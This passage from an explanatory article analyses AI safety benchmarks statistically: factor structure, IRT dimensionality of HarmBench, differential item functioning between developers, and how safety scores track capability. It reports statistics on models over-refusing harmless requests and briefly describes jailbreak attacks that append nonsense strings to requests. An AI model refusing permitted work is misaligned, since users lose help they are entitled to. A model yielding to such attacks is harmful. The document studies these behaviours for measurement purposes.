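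The correlations between the three benchmarks show why. The mean of 0.89, −0.77 and −0.67 is −0.18, or 0.78 after reversal. If r̄ is the mean correlation, the average of three standardised scores has a variance of

(1 + 2r̄) / 3

This gives a variance of 0.21 before reversal and 0.85 after, so the standard deviation doubles from 0.46 to 0.92. The noise from using only 25 items stays the same, because reversing a score doesn't change the size of its errors. By a rough calculation, noise that limits recovery to 0.79 before reversal would limit it to about 0.93 afterwards. Cancellation therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

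Reversal also improves recovery of the average of all eight benchmarks, from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items. This gain is larger than the researchers got from replacing random selection with any of their item-selection methods. Across the seven averages, the mean correlation and recovery have a rank correlation of 0.93. The averages share many of the same benchmarks, so the 0.93 is weaker evidence than the comparison before and after reversal.

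Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the average easier to estimate, but it doesn't make the average a better safety score. Suppose a developer makes a model stricter, and its scores rise by 10 points on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, fall by 10 on OR-Bench-Hard and stay the same on the other four. The unweighted average of all eight rises by 20 / 8 = 2.5 points, even though the model's gain on harmful requests only matches its loss on harmless ones. With OR-Bench-Hard reversed, the average rises by 5 points, because refusing harmless requests now raises the score. The reversed average is a consistent measure of strictness, so it is useful to someone studying that but could mislead a buyer who wants a helpful model.

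The stricter model gains in the unreversed average because three benchmarks reward refusal and only one penalises it. Adding a fourth similar refusal test would increase the gain without measuring anything new. The same issue arises on public leaderboards such as HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one score. Stewart and colleagues identify four of the five as plausible tests of refusing harmful requests.

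Averaging one benchmark from each factor avoids this duplication, but the result doesn't measure a single trait. The average of Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA, one such set, has the lowest recovery in the table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call such averages incoherent. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a buyer may reasonably want an index of several unrelated qualities. Such an index takes more items to estimate, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each quality. The researchers recommend reporting the dimensions separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

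They also built a fixed 25-item test for each factor. On held-out models, these tests reproduced the full rankings at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random sets of 25 items. Careful item selection therefore helped most for truthfulness and hardly at all for contextual harm. These figures show how well short tests can reproduce the results of the longer ones, but not whether the longer tests measure what they are meant to.

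### Is over-refusal always the other end of refusal?

OR-Bench-Hard is the only benchmark in the study listed as an over-refusal test, so the negative end of the strictness axis depends on it. The trade-off also appears in *OR-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark and tested 32 models. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper's finding of a rank correlation of 0.878 between models' safety scores and over-refusal rates.

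*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reported a different result. It compared how often 72 models carried out harmful instructions with how often they refused harmless ones. The rank correlation was −0.099, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. If the two behaviors were opposite ends of one axis, models that carried out fewer harmful instructions should have refused more harmless ones.

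The choice of harmless prompts may explain the difference. In the robot test, 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, which limited how strong a correlation could appear. OR-Bench-Hard contains about 1,000 especially challenging prompts from a pool of 80,000, so it separates models that would score nearly the same on the robot test. The trade-off may therefore be strongest for requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, and weak or absent for ordinary ones.

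Another over-refusal test might also load differently on the factors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that several models refused harmless prompts much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) analyzed individual items in WildJailbreak, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless prompts, and found that the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning. A model may need to understand a strangely worded request before it can recognize that answering is safe, and that skill is different from leniency.

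Even in the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the trade-off is only partial. HarmBench shares 45% of its variance with OR-Bench-Hard (r = −0.67), and SORRY-Bench shares 59% (r = −0.77). Noise accounts for some of the remainder, but some models could still both refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

### Two factors with two benchmarks each

The refusal strictness factor would probably still appear if any one of its four benchmarks were removed, but the truthfulness and contextual harm factors would not. Without AdvBench, for example, no other benchmark would share a factor with Health-ORSC.

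The single correlation between the benchmarks in each pair also can't determine both loadings. Benchmarks for other factors add little information about truthfulness, because it is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, the best-measured factor. The truthfulness factor could therefore be nearly the same as one of its two benchmarks.

Neither pair's correlation is likely to be due to chance. If the 134 models were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.46 to 0.68 for the correlation of 0.58, and about 0.38 to 0.63 for the correlation of 0.52. Relationships between the models would widen these intervals, but probably not enough to include zero. It is harder to explain why the benchmarks in each pair correlate than to rule out chance.

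### Could string matching explain contextual harm?

AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the study that use string matching for scoring, according to the paper's table of benchmarks. The researchers don't discuss this shared scoring method as a possible cause of the third factor.

String matching could make scores on the two benchmarks correlate if refusing earned points on both. Suppose one model declines with a stock phrase, while another explains the danger and suggests a helpline. A language-model judge would probably pass both replies, but string matching would pass only the first. The first model would then score higher on both benchmarks even if the two models were equally safe, and the factor would partly measure how models phrase their refusals.

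The coincidence alone is only weak evidence. A random division of the eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would pair the two string-matched tests one time in 14. The explanation deserves attention mainly because other studies found that scoring has large effects. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' measurements correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. The judges disagreed most about replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or safety warnings, which string matching also handles badly.

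The other factors also correspond to scoring methods. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use language models as judges, while the truthfulness pair uses a classifier and a similarity score. Scoring is a less convincing explanation for refusal strictness, because judging errors would have to be very large to produce the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The two scoring programs for the truthfulness pair work differently, so they are less likely to make the same errors.

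The string-matching explanation for the third factor also depends on which Health-ORSC prompts Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues designed Health-ORSC-Bench mainly to measure over-refusal. They collected 2,306 harmful health-related prompts and used a language model to rewrite them as harmless ones, keeping 31,920 after filtering. They ran models on both the harmful and the harmless prompts and detected refusals by keyword. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 200 items, but they don't say which ones or whether a refusal earned the point.

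If the 200 prompts were harmful and refusals earned points, Health-ORSC was another refusal test, and models' use of stock refusal phrases on both tests could easily raise its correlation with AdvBench. If the prompts were harmless and answers earned points, phrasing would lower the correlation, because string matching would count a refusal without stock phrases as an answer, which loses points on AdvBench but gains them on Health-ORSC. The correlation of 0.58 would then have arisen despite the scoring method, and would mean that models which refused AdvBench's harmful requests also answered more harmless health questions. In that case, the factor would be closer to the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

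The item-level fit can't rule out a scoring effect, because it uses the same pass-or-fail verdicts. A better test would be to rescore the AdvBench and Health-ORSC replies with a language-model judge and the HarmBench replies with string matching. If the third factor comes from string matching, AdvBench should move towards the refusal tests and HarmBench should move away from them. The researchers have released the response data, so this may not require running the models again.

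The factor's name adds to the uncertainty because the study's list of benchmarks applies "contextual harm" only to Health-ORSC and describes AdvBench as a test of harm refusal. AdvBench consists of 520 harmful behaviors written for testing jailbreaks, which doesn't suggest that context plays a special role. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their factor names are "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs". In the blog post, they say they "eyeballed" the patterns carefully and that the names could use more validation.

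### Why Do-Not-Answer falls with TruthfulQA

The study lists Do-Not-Answer as a test of harm refusal, like HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it loaded on the truthfulness factor. Averaging the five tests listed under harm refusal would therefore mix two dimensions that are almost uncorrelated in this sample.

*Do-Not-Answer* (2023) counts a reply as safe if it refuses, disputes the assumption behind the question, or gives general advice with a suitable disclaimer. A model that rarely refuses can therefore do well by correcting false claims. TruthfulQA also rewards models for not repeating common falsehoods, so the factor the two benchmarks share may be a tendency to correct mistaken premises.

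Another possibility is that Do-Not-Answer no longer distinguishes models well by how readily they refuse. The original dataset has 939 prompts, and 802 remained after the researchers removed unanswered items and those with the same result for every model. If they started with the full dataset, 137 of the 188 items removed across all eight benchmarks came from Do-Not-Answer. Many of the remaining prompts may also be easy, in which case the models' positions would depend on a few unusual prompts or on the classifier's mistakes.

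The Do-Not-Answer dataset sorts replies into six categories, including refusing, disputing the premise and answering cautiously, which could help distinguish these explanations. If models that score high on the factor dispute premises more often than other models but refuse no more often, "truthfulness" would be a reasonable name for what the two benchmarks share. Classifier errors would be a more likely cause if their replies are spread across the categories in the same way as other models' replies.

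## Testing whether HarmBench measures one thing

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one θ per benchmark in the factor analysis in the previous section, which assumes that each benchmark measures a single dimension. Spagliardi and colleagues made the same assumption when they fitted a 2PL model to HarmBench. In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues tested this assumption on HarmBench results from the HELM Safety leaderboard.

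The paper tests whether the HarmBench score can measure harmful refusal, its term for a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests. If it can, one latent dimension should be enough to predict which models pass which items. Models at the same position on that dimension should also pass each item at the same rate, regardless of which company developed the model.

### Three saturated datasets

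*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) began with five benchmarks and 24 models. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful half of XSTest contain prompts that a model should refuse. The fifth benchmark, BBQ, tests for bias. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues chose SimpleSafetyTests, whose requests almost anyone would recognise as harmful, as a lower bound. They already saw signs of saturation among the best models and described HarmBench as the hardest of the five.

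The audit used release 1.17.0 of the leaderboard, which listed 87 models, 81 with complete results. The mean pass rate was 0.67 on HarmBench and between 0.92 and 0.94 on the other three datasets. At those higher rates, the average model failed only six to eight of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. The three datasets may still separate weak models from each other, but their results vary too little for an item-level analysis of this sample.

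Much of the remaining spread in HarmBench scores comes from open-weight models, which averaged 0.507, compared with 0.776 for closed models. OpenAI's models averaged 0.866 and Anthropic's 0.889. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry in a database of benchmark results lists even this dataset as saturated. The leaderboard can't show how newer models would do, because HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* ended new evaluations on June 1, 2026. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is among the latest models in the sample.

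### Turning HarmBench into a table of passes and fails

Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded each HarmBench reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both models gave it the top score. This left 398 of the 400 items usable, with 32,238 answers from the 81 models tested.

HarmBench sorts its items by type of task and by subject. The 199 standard items are direct requests for something harmful, the 99 contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items are requests for protected text such as song lyrics. The subjects are seven harm domains, including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Copyright is a category in both schemes and contains the same 100 items in both.

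A quick check of the correlations between items suggested more than one dimension. Stewart and colleagues generated random tables with the same pass rate for each item as the real data, and found that several eigenvalues from the real data exceeded those from the random tables. They rightly treat this only as a screening result, since differences in difficulty between items can also produce extra factors.

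Their main test therefore used IRT. An exploratory fit lets every item depend on every dimension, while a confirmatory fit assigns each item to one dimension in advance and estimates how strongly the dimensions correlate. The confirmatory fit with three dimensions in effect treats HarmBench as three related tests, so each model gets a separate θ for standard, contextual and copyright items.

### Predicting hidden answers

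Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted the equations to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits. The fitted solution can depend on where the software starts, so they ran each fit from 20 random starting points and kept the one that best matched the visible answers.

They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is the average of

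−ln(probability assigned to the answer that occurred)

If a fit predicts a pass with probability 0.9 and the model passes, the loss is 0.11. If the model fails, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63. As in the previous section, *e* raised to minus the log-loss is the typical probability per answer.

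| Fit | Dimensions | Parameters | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 1 | 479 | 0.330 | 71.9% |
| 2PL | 1 | 877 | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| 3PL | 1 | 1,275 | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 to 10 | 1,754 to 8,770 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75.1% to 75.4% |
| Confirmatory 1PL, by task type | 3 | 641 | 0.263 | 76.9% |
| Confirmatory 2PL, by task type | 3 | 1,039 | 0.258 | 77.3% |
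| Confirmatory 2PL, by harm domain | 7 | 1,363 | 0.255 | 77.5% |

The confirmatory 2PL with three dimensions beat the one-dimensional 3PL in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067, and from every starting point. Stewart and colleagues prefer it to the seven-dimensional fit, which predicts almost equally well but needs more parameters. They claim only that one dimension is too few, not that three is the true number.

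The 2PL result of 0.470 is a poor measure of how well one dimension can do. Since the 1PL is a special case of the 2PL, the 2PL at its best must match the visible answers at least as well. The published AIC values allow a check:

AIC = 2 × parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

Working backwards from this formula gives a log-loss on the visible answers of about 0.466 for the 2PL and 0.314 for the 1PL. The 2PL's higher loss on these answers means that the software failed to find a good solution, even with 20 attempts per split, and not that the model overfit. Anyone who compares 0.470 with 0.258 will greatly overestimate what the extra dimensions add.

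Comparing the two 1PL fits is fairer, because neither has discriminations to estimate. Going from one dimension to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263 and raises the typical probability by five percentage points. This is the strongest evidence in the audit against a single dimension, because the improvement requires only 162 extra parameters.

### Why a restricted fit can predict better

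An exploratory fit with three dimensions can reproduce anything the confirmatory fit can, because its unwanted discriminations can be zero. It still did worse on the hidden answers, at 0.284 against 0.258 for the confirmatory fit.

When the exploratory fit predicts the hidden answers worse than the confirmatory 2PL, the usual reason is overfitting. With a fifth of the answers hidden, each item has visible answers from only about 65 models. The confirmatory 2PL uses them to estimate one discrimination and one difficulty per item. The exploratory fit estimates three discriminations and a difficulty, and some of those estimates will follow chance patterns that don't recur in the hidden answers. The confirmatory 2PL uses HarmBench's categories to correctly set the other two discriminations to zero, whereas the exploratory fit has to estimate them from noisy data.

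However, overfitting can't be the whole explanation. An overfitted model should match the visible answers unusually well, but by the same AIC calculation, the exploratory fit has a log-loss of 0.243 on those answers, which is worse than the confirmatory fit's 0.225. The exploratory fit with ten dimensions also matched them slightly worse than the one with three. So the software again seems to have missed the best solutions, and the flat results from two to ten dimensions are weak evidence about how many dimensions HarmBench has.

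To check how much the categories themselves contribute, an analyst could divide the items at random into groups of 199, 99 and 100 and rerun the confirmatory fit. If the random groups predicted nearly as well as the real ones, the improvement would have come from the fitting procedure rather than from any difference between the types of task.

### The copyright items

In the three-dimensional fit, the standard and contextual dimensions correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at only 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. If the 81 models were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.68 to 0.86 for standard with contextual and 0.26 to 0.61 for standard with copyright. The seven harm domains have the same pattern. Most pairs of domains that don't involve copyright correlate at 0.65 to 0.85, while copyright correlates with the other domains at 0.34 to 0.64.

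Stewart and colleagues tested whether copyright accounts for all of the apparent multidimensionality by removing the copyright items and comparing a one-dimensional 2PL with a model that had separate dimensions for standard and contextual items. The separate dimensions reduced log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, and reduced it in each of five new splits. Standard and contextual items therefore still separate without copyright, but the typical probability rises only from 74.6% to 75.7%. The 0.015 reduction in log-loss is less than a quarter of the 0.067 reduction from giving the 1PL three dimensions on the full dataset. This comparison is rough because the two sets of items differ, but it suggests that copyright accounts for most of the evidence against a single dimension.

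A fitting problem may also explain part of the small remaining gain, since the baseline is again a one-dimensional 2PL, the type of fit that failed on the full dataset. Fitting a 1PL to the same 298 items would show whether the baseline was sound. Stewart and colleagues also caution that this result doesn't establish two distinct attributes.

They argue that the copyright dimension arises because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorized it during training. A model that can't recall a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse the request. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon depends more on whether the model recognises the request as harmful.

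The explanation is plausible, but HELM's scoring makes it less certain. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, used a hashing method to detect whether a reply contained the copyrighted text. HELM instead has language models grade the replies for harmfulness. If a model invents lyrics for a song it hasn't memorized, the hashing check should pass the reply because the text is wrong, but a language model judge might fail it because the model didn't refuse. Under HELM's scoring, the copyright dimension could therefore reflect developers' policies on protected material as much as memorization. Rescoring the same replies with the original check would help separate the two.

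Copyright items make up a quarter of the HarmBench score. A model scores 75% if it fails all of them and passes every other item. It also scores 75% if it passes every copyright item but gives at least partly unsafe replies to 100 of the other 298 requests, which cover topics such as cybercrime and chemical weapons.

The copyright items may matter less for the three factors in the previous section, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues may have left them out. They used 296 HarmBench items, close to the 298 that remain here after removing the copyright items. Spagliardi and colleagues, however, fitted one θ to HELM's full set of 400 items.

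### Comparing developers at the same level of refusal

The other test is for differential item functioning (DIF), where two groups pass an item at different rates despite having the same θ. In education, a wordy mathematics problem might be harder for pupils still learning English than for other pupils with the same mathematical ability. *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* describes the usual approach of matching pupils on total score before comparing their answers to each question.

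An item shows DIF when the gap between the groups on that item is larger or smaller than their θs would predict. A difference between the groups' averages is not itself DIF. If one developer's models refuse more often overall, they will have higher θs, and the matching accounts for that.

Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11, the only two developers with at least eight models in the sample. Their main method was the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed as a way to study test items. It works as follows:

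1. Estimate each model's θ and sort the models into three bands: low, middle and high.
2. For one item, count the passes and fails by each developer's models within each band.
3. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio, which compares one developer's odds of passing with the other's.
4. Take the logarithm of the odds ratio and ignore its sign, so that an advantage for either developer counts equally.
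5. Repeat for every item, and flag those where the result exceeds a cutoff.

The invented counts below are for one item.

| Band | OpenAI pass (A) | OpenAI fail (B) | Anthropic pass (C) | Anthropic fail (D) | Total (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Middle | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| High | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The combined odds ratio is

Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N) = 0.55 / 2.31 = 0.24

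In this example, an OpenAI model's odds of passing are about a quarter of those of an Anthropic model in the same band. With groups this small, a single verdict can change the result a lot. If one more Anthropic model in the low band had failed, the ratio would have been 0.41.

Stewart and colleagues used their fitted IRT equation to simulate 5,000 tables in which developers made no difference. They recorded the largest item result in each table and set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of those maximums. If the simulations are realistic, there is a 5% chance of flagging even one item when no item has DIF.

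### Thirteen flags, then one

When Stewart and colleagues matched models on a single HarmBench θ, the procedure flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they matched models separately within standard, contextual and copyright items, it flagged one. A check using logistic regression, which doesn't divide models into bands, flagged 17 items with the single θ and two with separate matching.

A single score that mixes different dimensions can create such flags. Suppose an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each pass 320 items, but the OpenAI model passes 80 copyright items and the Anthropic model passes 55. The two models count as equal when matched on total score, so the OpenAI model looks unexpectedly good on copyright items and unexpectedly bad on the rest. If most of the two developers' models differ in this way, many items will appear to have DIF. Matching on copyright items alone removes the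 discrepancy.

However, it can also hide a real difference between the developers. If one of them trained its models to decline every request for lyrics, those models would have higher copyright θs, and a comparison at equal θ would miss the difference, as Stewart and colleagues point out. This happens because the narrower θs are estimated from the same items that the procedure then tests. The drop from 13 flags to one fits their view that a single score mixes several dimensions, but it can't show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave alike within each category.

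Stewart and colleagues repeated the count with a less strict cutoff, set separately for each item, which should flag about 5% of items by chance. Much of the difference between developers also remained with this cutoff.

| Models matched on | Items | Flags, strict cutoff | Flags, separate cutoffs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 398 | 13 | 94 | 20 |
| Standard items | 199 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
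| Contextual items | 99 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright items | 100 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Narrower matching reduces the count from 94 to 50, still two and a half times the number expected by chance. Because the same 32 models answer every item, chance flags tend to cluster, so the excess is less certain than it looks. But the table is more consistent with many small differences between developers than with almost none. Matching within the seven harm domains also left two cybercrime items above the strict cutoff, and four with the logistic check.

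A lack of flags would be weak evidence that no items have DIF. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that one of the rules used by the Educational Testing Service often misses items with DIF, even in large samples. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is also best at finding items that favor the same group at every score level. If an item favored OpenAI's models among low scorers and Anthropic's among high scorers, the two differences could cancel out and the procedure could miss the item.

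It is also unclear how good the single-score matching was. If the θs and simulated tables came from the one-dimensional 2PL, which fit poorly, the original 13 flags may be partly an artifact of that poor fit. Repeating the comparison with θs from the 1PL would show whether they are.

Stewart and colleagues also compared the 48 closed models with the 33 open-weight ones and found no items above the strict cutoff, whether they matched models on a single score or more narrowly. The groups' average pass rates differ by 27 percentage points, so groups can differ widely in overall refusal without any strong DIF.

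### Direct requests and strict marking

The audit applies to HELM's version of HarmBench, which sends each request directly to the model. The original evaluation combined the requests with 16 kinds of attack designed to get past a model's safeguards. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench with and without one of these, which adds a string of apparent nonsense after the request. Scores were 25.9% lower on average with the attack. The models' order also changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two sets of scores, and GPT-4 Turbo fell from third to sixth. Resistance to attacks may therefore be a further dimension, which can't be measured with direct requests.

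The strict threshold for a pass also discards information. A reply that one judge marked slightly below the maximum counts the same as complete instructions for a crime. If the judges were more reluctant to give top marks to one kind of item, such as copyright requests answered with a short quotation, the threshold could make that kind look more distinct than it is. Stewart and colleagues considered an equation that keeps all the grades, but decided that 81 models were too few to estimate its extra parameters reliably.

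### Hidden answers and hidden models

Stenhaug and Domingue (2022), in *Predictive Fit Metrics for Item Response Models*, distinguish between predicting missing answers from people already in the data and predicting all the answers of someone new. Stewart and colleagues tested only the first kind of prediction. When they hid a fifth of the answers, each model usually still had about 318 of its 398 answers visible, which is plenty to estimate its position on three dimensions.

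The visible answers may also include those of a near-copy, which can make extra dimensions look more useful than they are. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear twice in the table, with and without extended thinking, so Anthropic's 11 rows contain nine distinct models. DeepSeek-R1 appears with its reasoning shown and hidden, and two of IBM's Granite models appear with and without an added safety filter.

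All five splits contain the same 81 models, so the small variation between them shows only that the result doesn't depend on which answers were hidden. A different set of models might give different correlations between the three dimensions. As with factor analysis, holding out whole model families would be a stricter test. An analyst could estimate the item parameters without any of one developer's models, estimate each of those models' positions on the three dimensions from half of its answers, and predict the other half.

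## Separating safety from general capability

More capable models do better on most tests, including many safety tests. If a suite mixes safety and capability tests, its first dimension may therefore be general capability, even if the analyst labels it something else.

Suppose six reasoning tests correlate at 0.7 with each other, two refusal tests correlate at 0.8, and each refusal test correlates at only 0.2 with each reasoning test. The first principal component explains 58% of the variance, with loadings of 0.86 on the reasoning tests and 0.36 on the refusal tests. It mostly measures reasoning, though it could be mistaken for a measure of overall quality because all the loadings are positive. If the correlations stayed the same but there were two reasoning tests and six refusal tests, the first component would explain 64% of the variance and mostly measure refusal.

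If an analyst leaves out the capability tests, capability can still affect the safety scores, but the analyst no longer has the data to find out how much.

### Correlating safety scores with a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a simple check. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They tested models such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so their figures are now history, but the procedure works on any model sample:

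1. Collect the models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used twelve, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
2. Standardise each column and find the first principal component.
3. Use each model's position on that component as its capability score.
4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and calculate the rank correlation with the capability score.

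They did this separately for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The chat-model figure corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 8.5, and noise in a table this size would produce one of about 2.8. Eleven of the twelve benchmarks correlated with the chat models' capability score at 0.80 or more, so a plain average would have ranked the models in nearly the same order. Among base models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with estimated training compute.

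Ren and colleagues classified correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the average correlation among chat models between capability benchmarks was 0.675.

| Benchmark | What earns a higher score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long documents | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 | 0.70 |
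| MT-Bench | Giving replies that a language-model judge rates highly | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when the text settles the question | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing less preference for stereotypes | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Not complying with harmful requests | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not falling back on stereotypes when the text leaves the question open | −0.37 | 0.31 |
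| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 | −0.91 |

QuALITY is in the table because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Overall, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

The ETHICS row shows how averaging can strengthen the correlation with capability. Among chat models, the five parts of ETHICS correlated with the capability score at between 0.39 and 0.75, but the combined score correlated at 0.82. This is expected if the parts share mainly capability, because averaging partly cancels what is specific to each part, including any distinct moral skill, and keeps what they have in common.

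Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability more than tests of a model's tendencies do, since ETHICS correlated positively with capability and sycophancy negatively. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation each time. TruthfulQA supports the warning because its correlation with capability depended heavily on how they scored it. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 0.33 if an answer only had to be true and 0.73 if it also had to be informative. A model can be scored as truthful for declining to comment, which takes little knowledge.

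These results make some earlier findings harder to interpret. Part of the truthfulness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found could be capability, because their models varied enormously in size and their factor analysis included no capability benchmark. Adding a few reasoning scores for the same 134 models would show how much. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one θ to SafetyBench and another to the biology part of WMDP. In the older chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, capability correlated at 0.72 with SafetyBench scores and at −0.88 with WMDP scores, so both θs may largely measure capability, but in opposite directions.

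The low correlations are imprecise. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval for HarmBench's correlation of −0.18 would run from about −0.53 to 0.22. They weren't independent, since eight were Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. The true correlation could therefore be zero or moderate.

### Capability inside a scoring rule

Sometimes the definition of a safety score guarantees that it will track capability. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For yes-or-no predictions, it splits into two parts:

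Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here means how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part of the Brier score is zero for both. The second part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate model scores better.

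Among chat models, the Brier score on MMLU had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error, which measures only calibration, had a correlation of 0.20 (both measures were reversed so that higher was better). Ren and colleagues recommend root mean square calibration error for comparing models. Changing the scoring rule separates calibration from capability without a regression or factor model. This works because calibration has an exact definition. Nobody has a comparable formula for other quantities, such as the part of a refusal score that comes from understanding the request.

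### What a correlation with capability can show

Two tests can correlate highly without measuring the same thing. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would make capability and safety correlate even if neither causes the other. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation with capability could turn positive without any change to its questions. The reader added that researchers could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing more models with safety interventions.

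One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't establish an intrinsic or causal connection, and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used. The researcher defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models scale up, and thought the method makes most sense for models trained with similar techniques, or even within one family.

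The paper's figures support this reply. HarmBench correlated with capability at −0.66 among base models but only −0.18 among chat models, probably because stronger base models are better at producing harmful text and have no refusal training to stop them. In chat models, refusal training weakens the link between capability and harmful output. The correlation for the ambiguous BBQ questions changed sign, from 0.31 among base models to −0.37 among chat models. Ren and colleagues say their results generally don't change much between the two kinds of model, which is true of WMDP and sycophancy but not of HarmBench or the ambiguous BBQ questions.

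A capability correlation is therefore a good reason to doubt that a higher safety score reflects better safety training, but the benchmark may still be worth keeping. ETHICS and capability share about two-thirds of their variance in ranks (0.82² = 0.67), and the other third may include real differences in moral judgement as well as noise. We also can't infer from the correlation whether the measured property matters. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that scaling won't fix. That may be sensible for allocating research money, but someone choosing between two existing models still needs to know which one gives true answers more often.

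### Two dimensions without labels

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) estimates capability and safety together from individual items, without first building a capability score. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional IRT model to results from 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from Ai2's safety suite. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, but it produced two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

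Ai2 then correlated each benchmark's scores with the models' estimated positions on the two dimensions. The published correlations with the safety dimension are negative for benchmarks such as HarmBench, presumably because the fitted axis happened to run from safe to unsafe. The table shows these correlations with their signs reversed, so that a positive number means safer.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety (sign reversed) |
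|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ is a bias test that behaves like a reasoning test. In one question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid assumptions about age. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy was associated with reasoning, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* labels one factor "Entailment & bias" after the tasks that loaded on it. Ren and colleagues found that only the disambiguated questions tracked capability in chat models. A single BBQ score can hide a model's tendency to stereotype if the model is good at reading comprehension.

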